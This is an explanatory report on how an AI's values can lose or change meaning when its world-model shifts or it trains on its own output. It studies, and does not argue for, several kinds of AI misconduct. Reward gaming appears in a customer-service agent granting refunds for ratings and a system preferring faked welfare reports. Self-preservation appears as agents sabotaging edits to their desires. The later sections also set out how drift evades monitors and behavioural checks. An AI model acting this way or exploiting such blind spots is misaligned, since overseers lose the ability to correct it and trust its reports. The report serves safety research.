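De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, gave the map in the table. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is not in the paper. Under that goal, each step to the right in the old corridor was worth one more point, from 0 to 3.

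| New position | Matching old position | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each old step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With the original goal, the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, which is the answer de Blanc considers most plausible.

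The map is accurate at the ends but inaccurate in the middle, because the old model's four states can't fully represent the new model's five. From new position 3, a step right always leads to position 4. When the step is computed by mapping to the old model and back, position 4 has a probability of only 36%, and the end position has 50%. The goal still carries over because it depends on an end position, which the agent can see.

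De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It needs a finite number of states and an unchanged set of actions and sensors, and the search isn't feasible for large ontologies.

The method has a further limitation because its conditions do not depend on U. Suppose the old model includes a coin sealed in a box that the agent can never open, and the agent prefers heads. The coin affects no observation and no other event. A map that matches new heads with old heads therefore scores the same as one that matches new heads with old tails, but the second map reverses the preference. The method can carry over only distinctions that affect the agent's predictions, while people often care about things they will never observe.

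### Two objections to the mapping

One objection is that the agent shouldn't need to construct φ from scratch, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist adopt a new theory usually shows how the new terms relate to the old. For example, special relativity put an upper limit on relative velocities and included a rule for combining them, which shows how the old velocities fit in. This works well for explicit theories, but a neural network that changes through millions of small weight updates produces no such account. Its developers can still save the old version and compare the two.

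The more serious objection is that U′ may be well defined and still not be what the agent would want. Suppose an agent knows ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its own number. It then learns that there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, U′ stays constant from 30 to 39, then jumps a whole point at 40. A smooth function such as (x − 4.5)/10 seems closer to the original goal, and its average over each block of ten equals the value of the old position.

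De Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so it can smooth some of the steps. In the corridor, it gave the middle position a value of 1.5 rather than 1 or 2. But the five values, 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, are still unevenly spaced, and the method isn't designed to space them evenly.

One proposed remedy gives the agent preferences about utility functions, for instance that they should be smooth, symmetrical and simple. The agent then picks the function that best satisfies these preferences, among those whose average over each old state equals that state's old value. The difficulty is then how to choose the preferences. For example, if an agent is averse to risk with one resource and later discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious to be with the new one.

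### Values learned on top of a learned model

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, describes an agent that learns a world-model from experience. By default, this model is "a big mess of unlabeled items referencing each other". The agent's value function, or critic, is defined on those items, which are latent variables, meaning that the model infers them instead of observing them directly. This design is likelier for an advanced system than goals defined by hand over a list of states, which few people expect to write.

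A separate algorithm adjusts the values. If the agent values a scenario at 10 and the reward is −5, the algorithm lowers the value of whatever parts of the world-model were active at the time. The algorithm has no information about what those parts represent. Byrnes compares it to a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires by rules of thumb.

The algorithm updates only when a prediction is wrong. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The child doesn't come to desire the signals, because the reward is already fully predicted and there is no error to correct. This could cause trouble when a world-model replaces one concept with another, because the new concept doesn't automatically inherit the old one's value. Unless the two share features, the new concept has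 to gain value from further rewards.

If a hand-written utility function looks up the positions of atoms and the new world-model has no such category, the program may stop with an error. It may instead count the atoms, find none and return zero, and the agent would then behave as if the world held nothing of value. A learned function usually gives no such error. The formula w · h + b returns a number for every list h of the right length, including lists that no situation produced when w was fitted. If training starts to use a previously idle coordinate, the function multiplies it by whatever weight w already has for that coordinate.

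An agent might protect its values against changes that it can foresee. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes considers attaching a high value to the activations for "human flourishing". He argues that the agent wouldn't then persuade itself that the phrase is another term for hydrogen, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon doesn't respond to a threat against it by deciding that "the moon" is a paper circle on the ceiling. This argument covers a redefinition that the agent considers as a plan, but not one that happens as a side effect of learning, which the agent never evaluates. Byrnes also asks how anyone would know that the chosen activations stand for human flourishing and not for a person saying the words.

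Continued reward can correct such errors, but it also carries risks. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, distinguishes learning about the world, which an agent can't do without, from updating its desires. If the desire updates continue indefinitely, desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes, and the agent may learn to force people to give it positive feedback. If developers stop the desire updates, the desires stay attached to a world-model that keeps changing, which leaves the agent vulnerable to ontological crises. Byrnes sees problems with both options and has no solution.

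He does suggest that the human brain updates some desires selectively. On his account, the brain updates a learned detector for other people only when simple built-in cues, such as faces and voices, indicate that someone is present. The rest of the time the detector's learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people, including people far away. In this report's terms, the detector is a frozen reader that is refitted whenever reliable labels are available. Byrnes's later post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still lists a "value drift dilemma" among the problems he is struggling with.

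### Evaluating in the original ontology

A natural proposal is to let the agent build any model for prediction but require it to assign value only in its original concepts. People may do something similar. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* observes that emotions attach to the mind's built-in picture of the world, so imagining fast-moving particles doesn't produce a feeling of warmth, even though heat consists of such movement. It advises someone who values warmth to picture warmth whenever they think about the particles.

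That advice works only if the person already knows which particles amount to heat. Similarly, an agent with two ontologies still needs a map from the new one to the old, so the proposal leads back to de Blanc's problem. Keeping the old encoder, as some developers do for probes, provides such a map for inputs like text or camera images, but it doesn't directly help with planning. An agent may imagine a possible future entirely in the states of its new model, which leaves no image for the old encoder to read. The agent could generate an image from the imagined state, but the old encoder would then evaluate how the future looks, and could rate a bad future highly because it looks good.

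The restriction must also apply only to evaluation, not to the hypotheses the agent can consider. Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible but can only consider hypotheses in which everything is made of classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it might conclude that it lives in a simulation run on an enormous computer made of classical atoms. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation.

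It isn't clear how far prediction and evaluation can be separated. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) asks whether developers can "lock" an agent's ontology without damaging its ability to learn, since an agent that can't form new concepts may not be able to update its beliefs reliably. Locking only the ontology used for evaluation avoids this problem, but, as with a frozen encoder, the agent can't value or disvalue any distinction that its first ontology lacked.

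### Extending old concepts to new cases

Another answer is to let concepts change and use existing values to decide how. Before aeroplanes, a landowner's rights could extend upwards without limit, because nobody had reason to ask where they stopped. Once people could fly, they had to revise the concept of land ownership, and could do so by asking what it was for. A plane flying high enough doesn't harm the landowner, and getting permission from every owner along a route would make flying impractical. For an AI, the corresponding rule would be to choose the new version of a concept that leads to the most reward, as defined over the old world-model.

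Without the last condition, an agent that has learned to stay in a box, and then learns that location isn't fundamental in physics, could redefine "in the box" in whatever way suits its other goals. A physicist who learns the same thing still avoids stepping out of a sixth-floor window, because pain and hunger don't depend on theories of space. Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the brainstem has its own sensory processing, separate from the learned world-model, and receives information such as the body's salt level directly. An AI could have similar fixed sensors, but they can only anchor values that a simple sensor can measure, which excludes values such as fairness.

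Even with fixed rewards, old values may not determine how to redefine a concept when the world-model changes. A landowner who cared mainly about control and a traveller who cared mainly about convenience could redefine ownership differently without either being mistaken. Stuart Armstrong works on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes cases ranging from a car in a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it can be "really not clear what to do".

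Arbital proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default value Y as it valued X. It presents this as a recommendation, not a requirement of logic. An agent that stops caring about warmth when it learns about particles is as consistent as one that keeps caring. The default gives no single answer if the old concept covered two different things. Someone who valued both the heat of a fire and the "heat" of chili peppers has to decide whether both still count.

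### Choosing values that would survive

Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving an agent only values whose concepts are likely to last. In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that many human values would qualify. He gives the example of someone who dislikes betting and then comes to see every action under uncertainty as a kind of bet, so the preference no longer separates some actions from others. Ngo argues that many human values began as rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, and that the concepts in such rules are often too messy to survive a deeper understanding.

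One commenter replied that betting is still a good category. Buying groceries carries little risk, so it differs from what we usually call betting even if a theory counts both as bets. Another objected to Ngo's suggestion that happiness might not make sense as a concept once we fully understand minds. If a future system chose models of people that left out happiness, this commenter would say it had failed to respect how people want to be understood. On this view, whether a concept survives depends partly on which models are chosen, and values can legitimately influence that choice.

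In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a related process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He considers it the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire far-reaching goals that conflict with human interests. So durability is a questionable basis for choosing values. A goal about the amount of hydrogen in the universe will probably stay well defined for longer than one about friendship, but that is no reason to prefer it.

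### When a value counts as the same

All these proposals aim to preserve a value, so they need a test of whether they have succeeded. The test in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) is whether the goal still brings about the same intended outcome after the agent's categories change. This test is usable if someone outside the agent can recognise the outcome. It doesn't apply to what Pärnpuu calls warrantless goals, such as finding a person's sister when that person has no sister, because there was never an outcome to preserve.

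Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Ngo's post, suggests that surviving a change of ontology may be part of what makes something a value. A child who looks forward to a cake and learns that there isn't one still has the same values, but the world satisfies them less well. Ruthenis thinks the same is true of someone who stops believing in God. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that for a believer God is part of the concept of a world, rather than one desirable thing in it. On that view the same person remains, but a new agent has replaced the old one, which would not have accepted it as a successor.

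Ruthenis's definition makes it hard to test the claim that values survive, since anything that disappears can be reclassified as a belief or a habit. People may reclassify their own past values in the same way. For most of human history, wanting sex and having children went together, and contraception separated them. Many people today would say that their real values survived. A survey taken before contraception would probably have found mixed answers about which part mattered, and some people still reject the separation. If people label whatever remains as their "true values" afterwards, human experience is weaker evidence than it seems that a mind can keep its values through such changes.

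A fairer test would use the standards of the agent as it was before the change. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* develops such a test for a related situation, in which an AI tries to help people whose concepts it doesn't share. It builds on John Wentworth's claim that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. Suppose people want to eliminate depression and think of it as a single hidden condition. The AI's more detailed model has many symptoms that reinforce one another but no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is cured, and it would do a poor job if it used their cruder model. Wentworth proposes translating between the two models, but a good translation may not exist.

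Under the essay's alternative, people should have reason to believe, in their own terms, that the AI's estimates track the real condition. The estimates must correlate with the truth rather than with people's opinions, because an AI that aimed to match opinions could succeed by deceiving people. People can meet this standard without understanding the better model, just as a patient can trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own.

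For a single agent before and after an update, the test is whether the old version, using its own concepts, would accept the new version's judgements as better informed about the same thing. Developers who keep the old version could present some cases to both versions. But the old version may not be a reliable judge of the cases that matter most. The essay describes a society whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep their rules about honesty and family, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. If asked in advance, they might not trust any of their own likely reactions.

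One commenter on the essay objects that such cases are contrived, because most values don't depend on a single variable. Pärnpuu makes a similar point about stealing. A person may oppose it out of honesty, fear of punishment and the experience of having been robbed, so losing one of these reasons changes little. Such redundancy would also protect a learned value function, as long as a single update doesn't shift all of its inputs.

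## Could values change meaning without a visible signal? The argument, premise by premise

A self-improving system, as meant here, is one whose own outputs, data or code drive its further training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process in general terms. An agent has components θ: its model, memory, tools and workflow. It attempts a task, which leaves a record of states and actions τ and earns feedback r. An update rule f then produces the next version:

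θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The feedback may come from the environment or from the agent's own criticism of its work. When an update based on this feedback changes the model's weights, the representations can drift as they do in ordinary training, but people have less control over the data.

The worry is that such a system's values could come to mean something else without anyone noticing. The argument has four premises:

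1. The system's choices depend on a part that reads values off learned representations.
2. Those representations change as the system trains, in ways that alter the reading.
3. Nothing corrects the reading back to its original meaning.
4. The checks in use do not show the change.

All four premises have to hold in the same system at the same time, so evidence for each from a different model supports the conclusion less than it might seem to.

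### Do choices depend on a value readout?

Premise 1 is true by design for some systems. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes agents whose value function an engineer could find in the computer's memory, even if nobody could interpret it. A language model has no part that its developers labelled as its values, so researchers have to look for one.

Gilg and colleagues found a good candidate in Gemma-3-27B. They added their preference direction to the activations for one task's text, subtracted it from the activations for another task's text, and had the model choose between them. As they went from strongly negative to strongly positive steering, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

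A choice can also depend on a value-like state that leaves no trace in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, models first wrote passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7". The researchers then ran the same text through each model again, adding a direction for good or bad feeling at the passages about one place. They stopped adding it before the model chose a place. In five of seven models, the more positive the added state, the more the model favoured that place.

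These experiments show that pushing on a direction can control choices, but not whether ordinary choices depend on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. A small Qwen model moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In some runs, a message announced the outcome three steps ahead. The researchers found the direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding this direction at its natural size changed 3.8% of the model's moves, whereas a real announcement of a bad outcome changed about 41%. Removing the direction reduced the gap between behaviour after good and bad announcements only from 0.313 to 0.303. Most of the announcement's effect must have reached the model's choices some other way.

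Reinforcement learning on the maze made the model depend more on the direction. Removing the direction at three layers then reduced the gap by 19%, compared with 2% before training. This was a single training run, and four-fifths of the effect still didn't go through the direction. Even so, the result suggests that training on rewards can make a language model more like the systems for which premise 1 is true.

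The direction that best reads a concept also usually differs from the one that best drives behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32. An outside probe may therefore read a model's preferences accurately from a place that its choices don't depend on. This makes premise 1 harder to establish for language models. It also lends some support to premise 4, because a monitor in the wrong place could miss a change in the part that choices do depend on.

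The argument is much weaker if a model's values are spread over many directions and layers. Drift in one direction would then affect only part of them, and training adjusts the later layers along with the earlier ones. The model's values could still change, but through ordinary learning, not because drifted inputs caused a separate component to produce wrong outputs.

### Do representations keep moving, or settle?

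Tests with frozen probes and old task heads show that continued training often changes representations enough to matter. The few value-related directions that researchers have tracked were more stable. The valence direction in OLMo-2-32B hardly moved after pretraining, though this may be partly because the researchers computed it from the same passages at every stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a direction for recognising tests in two Olmo models. The direction's cosine similarity was at least 0.998 between the three stages after pretraining, but only 0.72 and 0.83 (angles of 44° and 34°) between those stages and the base models, so most of the movement happened in the first stage after pretraining.

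A cosine compares only directions, though, and what a direction represents can also change. When Li and colleagues recomputed their good–bad direction after the maze training, it accounted for 38% of the explained variance in a prediction of the remaining reward, up from 3%. All these results cover a few training stages that developers ran themselves, so applying them to many rounds of self-training is an extrapolation.

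A more general objection is that capable models may settle on the same concepts because they model the same world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this has to happen. Suppose an old and a new version of a system make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The old version's variable Λ needs two properties:

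- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium has both properties. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine it, and once the temperature is known, one part gives no further information about distant parts.

If Λ has both properties, it is a function of whatever mediating variable the new version uses, so Λ = g(Λ_new). This is because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Λ_new, and Λ is something they have in common. Redundancy is necessary because the new version might use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, and then the old concept survives only if X₁ alone determines it. If the two properties hold only approximately, so does the result.

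For concepts like temperature, the theorem rules out erasure but not relocation or repurposing. If the old values were V(Λ), the correct new values are V(g(Λ_new)). The theorem guarantees that g exists, but not that an old reader applies it. Many things that people value may also lack redundancy. For example, someone's private suffering may show in few places or none. An improved system also typically predicts better than the old one, so the theorem covers only the observations on which the two still agree.

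The empirical counterpart is the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they scale up, even when one learns from images and another from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures give inflated scores to large models. Two unrelated representations get a positive score that grows with their width, and searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further in deep models. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs, measured how much similarity arose by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

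After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs close together, and chance inflates this measure much less. For example, with 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks share on average only 1% of each input's ten nearest neighbours. But the distances between neighbours differed across networks. This matters for values because trade-offs depend on how far apart outcomes are as well as on which ones are alike.

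Shared design explains some of the remaining similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones had 0.612. But there is still some real convergence. Bakker and Louizos hid the anchors' identities and matched them between models using only the distances among them, getting 20.7% right, against 0.16% by chance.

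*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that any claim of convergence depends on which differences researchers ignore. If they ignore every invertible linear change, and the networks have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, almost any two networks count as the same. Yet such changes can change a frozen reader's output. Convergence would make it easier to build a new reader or a translation, but it wouldn't keep an old reader valid.

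### What could correct the reading

Premise 3 assumes that the reading had a clear meaning to begin with, and it may not have. Li and colleagues fitted their direction on maze runs with an announcement, then applied it to runs without one. Across four models, the direction kept only 24% to 55% of its above-chance performance, although the environment had just reported the score change in both kinds of run. The reading therefore depended on both the outcome and how it was presented to the model.

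Some forms of self-training contain nothing that refers back to the original model. In self-distillation, a model learns to write without a hint what it would have written with one. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeated this so that each updated model became the next teacher. For a prompt x and a hint c, one version of the loss adds up, over the tokens of an answer,

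KL( π_θ(· | x, c) ‖ π_θ(· | x) )

where π_θ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The teacher on the left and the student on the right both use the current weights θ. If one round moves the model slightly, the next round starts from the new position, and no term pulls it back.

Developers can add such a term. *Value Drifts* (2025) measured the stances that language models expressed during training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that can penalise a model for moving away from a fixed reference model. The stances changed minimally under a strong penalty and more under a weaker one. But the penalty acts only on outputs, so the internal states can still change.

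Joint training is another possible correction, but, as with task heads and critics, it covers only situations that still appear in training. It also needs feedback from outside the agent, because the agent's criticism of its own work relies on the same changing representations and may make the same mistake.

A system might also protect its own values. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* predicts that an agent which understands how rewards edit its desires will by default try to sabotage the editing, much as a parent would resist any process that made them stop loving their children. But this objection can also support premise 3, because an agent that disabled the editing would avoid unwanted changes but lose the process that ties its desires to things in the world.

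To protect its values, a system would also have to notice that they had changed. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* tested a related case by adding a direction for good or bad feeling to OLMo-2-32B's states and giving the model a tool that removed it. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when the direction was strongly negative, about 7% when it was random, and 4–5% when it was positive. The model evidently reacted to how bad the state was, and it mostly left the positive distortion in place. If that pattern holds more widely, a system would be least likely to resist drift that makes its situation seem better than it is.

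### Two changes that pass common checks

To assess premise 4, we can work out what a given check would show. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests a design in which a simple function combines dozens of learned assessments of a plan. The smallest version is V = f₁ + f₂. Let f₁ measure people's health and f₂ their freedom, and suppose training doubles the scale of f₁.

| Outcome | Health, f₁ (before) | Freedom, f₂ | V before | V after |
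|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 13 |

The system used to prefer A and now prefers B. But f₁ still ranks B higher and f₂ still ranks A higher, so each feature, tested separately, has the same AUC as before. Neither feature has changed direction, so the cosines are still 1.

The preference between two outcomes reverses when the features disagree and the difference in freedom is between one and two times the original difference in health. If the differences are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, this happens for about 10% of pairs. (The weightings (1, 1) and (2, 1) are 18.4° apart, and 18.4/180 is 0.102.)

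Comparing V itself before and after would reveal the change. The old and new totals have a correlation of 0.95, but the spread of V has grown by 58%. A realignment map fitted on varied inputs would also find and undo the factor of two. A common shift doesn't affect a choice between outcomes based on a value readout, though it can ruin a detector's threshold. Doubling one feature's scale can reverse such a choice, even though it leaves a detector's ranking intact.

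Comparing V also fails to detect the change in the second example. Suppose a value axis, a single coordinate of the state, equals (a + b)/2, where a is people's welfare and b is the welfare they report. After more training, it equals b alone. In every stored input, people report their welfare accurately, so a = b and the axis has the same value before and after the training.

| Situation | Welfare, a | Reported welfare, b | Reading before | Reading after |
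|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stored input | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| People suffer but report that all is well | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every score on the stored inputs is unchanged, so a realignment map from the new reading to the old one is the identity, with no error. Refitting the readout to labels for true welfare doesn't help either, because those labels also equal b. But suppose the system can either raise everyone's welfare to 0.8 or fake perfect reports while welfare falls to zero. Previously it would have chosen the first option, which scored 0.8 against 0.5 for the second, but now it chooses the second, which scores 1 against 0.8 for the first.

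Training on such inputs doesn't resist the change. When a = b, any mixture αa + (1 − α)b gives the same output, so the loss is the same for every α. The value of α could then shift because of noise in training, or because reports are easier to read than welfare itself.

A few inputs in which a and b differ would reveal the change if someone checks individual scores. Suppose welfare and reported welfare differ by 1 in ten of 1,000 stored inputs. Each of those ten scores changes by 0.5, but the average change over all 1,000 is only 0.005.

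Changes like these can also build up over many versions. If each version moves a reading by 2% and the alarm goes off at a 5% change, ten versions can move the reading by about 20% without setting it off. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for recursive self-improvement, therefore compares each version with the first one instead of the one before it. This would catch a gradual version of the first example but not the second, because the stored inputs show no change however far apart the versions are.

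A reader transferred to a new model may no longer read what drives that model's choices. When Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to transfer directions between different models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs.

The main objection to premise 4 is that developers can test what the system does without looking at any internal state. They could give it a chance to fake reports of welfare and see whether it does. This works if they think of the right situation to test, which in the second example means suspecting that reports of welfare might not match actual welfare. The same suspicion would have led them to add such cases to the stored inputs, so behavioural tests and internal checks can miss the same problem.

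### What happens when systems train on their own output

The clearest measurements come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They chose 20 harmful prompts that the starting models answered safely, then ran repeated self-distillation with a harmless hint, such as the single word "Excellent". The table shows how often the models complied with a separate set of harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

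| Training with the hint "Excellent" | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful prompts, teacher writes the answers | 97% | 94% |
| Selected harmless prompts, teacher writes the answers | 83% | 70% |
| Selected harmless prompts, student writes the answers | 53% | 70% |

The hint "I like Owls" also made both models much more compliant, while "Do not help with my request" didn't. In a more realistic version, a simulated user praised Qwen's refusals, and compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The effect grew with size across six Qwen3 models. In the largest, which has 32 billion weights, compliance rose by 64 percentage points. Performance on mathematics and following instructions stayed intact.

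These figures show how far the process can go, not what is typical. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest scores on held-out harmful questions, leaving out models that produced too much nonsense. The harmless prompts in the table came from a search that used an already misaligned model to find the most damaging updates. Randomly generated harmless prompts didn't cause the problem.

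It is also unclear whether the models' values changed. The updated models differed from the original mainly in their probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the hint slightly shifts how an answer begins and that repetition amplifies the shift. If so, the models may have become less likely to open with a refusal, while whatever they represent as good or bad stayed the same. The evidence comes from outputs, so it can't distinguish this from a change in values.

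Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in systems built to improve themselves. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent coding tasks and learn from solving them. Over 200 steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests trended downwards, although the model's self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Extra safety training afterwards raised the share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

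Another of their cases resembles the example of welfare and reported welfare, although the weights stayed fixed and only the agent's memory grew. A customer-service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Until that refund, high ratings had accompanied good service, so the earlier record showed no sign of the problem.

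*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. Six language models started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and repeatedly rewrote and tested it. Across 54 runs, the prompts kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a GPT-4o run with more than 100 changes. But the weights never changed, so the same trained model wrote and judged every version, and premise 2 didn't apply. Stroganov also measured the prompts' wording, not the models' behavior, and a prompt could keep the word "honesty" while the model's understanding of it changed.

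None of these experiments followed a value readout while a system trained on its own output. In some of them, self-training made behaviour less safe, and the training included no term to correct it. The change showed up in safety tests but not in capability tests, so premise 4 was true only for a developer who ran just the capability tests. Other experiments, on models that people trained, found directions that can control choices and frozen readers that fail. The claim that a value readout would change meaning in the same way inside a self-improving system is an extrapolation from those probes, heads and steering directions.

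The extrapolation is more plausible for some designs than for others, because a design that satisfies one premise may weaken another. A system with an explicit value function satisfies premise 1, but it usually keeps learning from rewards, which weakens premise 3. A language model that distils itself isn't corrected by rewards in this way, but it may also lack a separate value readout. The argument best fits a system that has an explicit value function, rarely receives outside rewards, and plans for situations it no longer meets in training.
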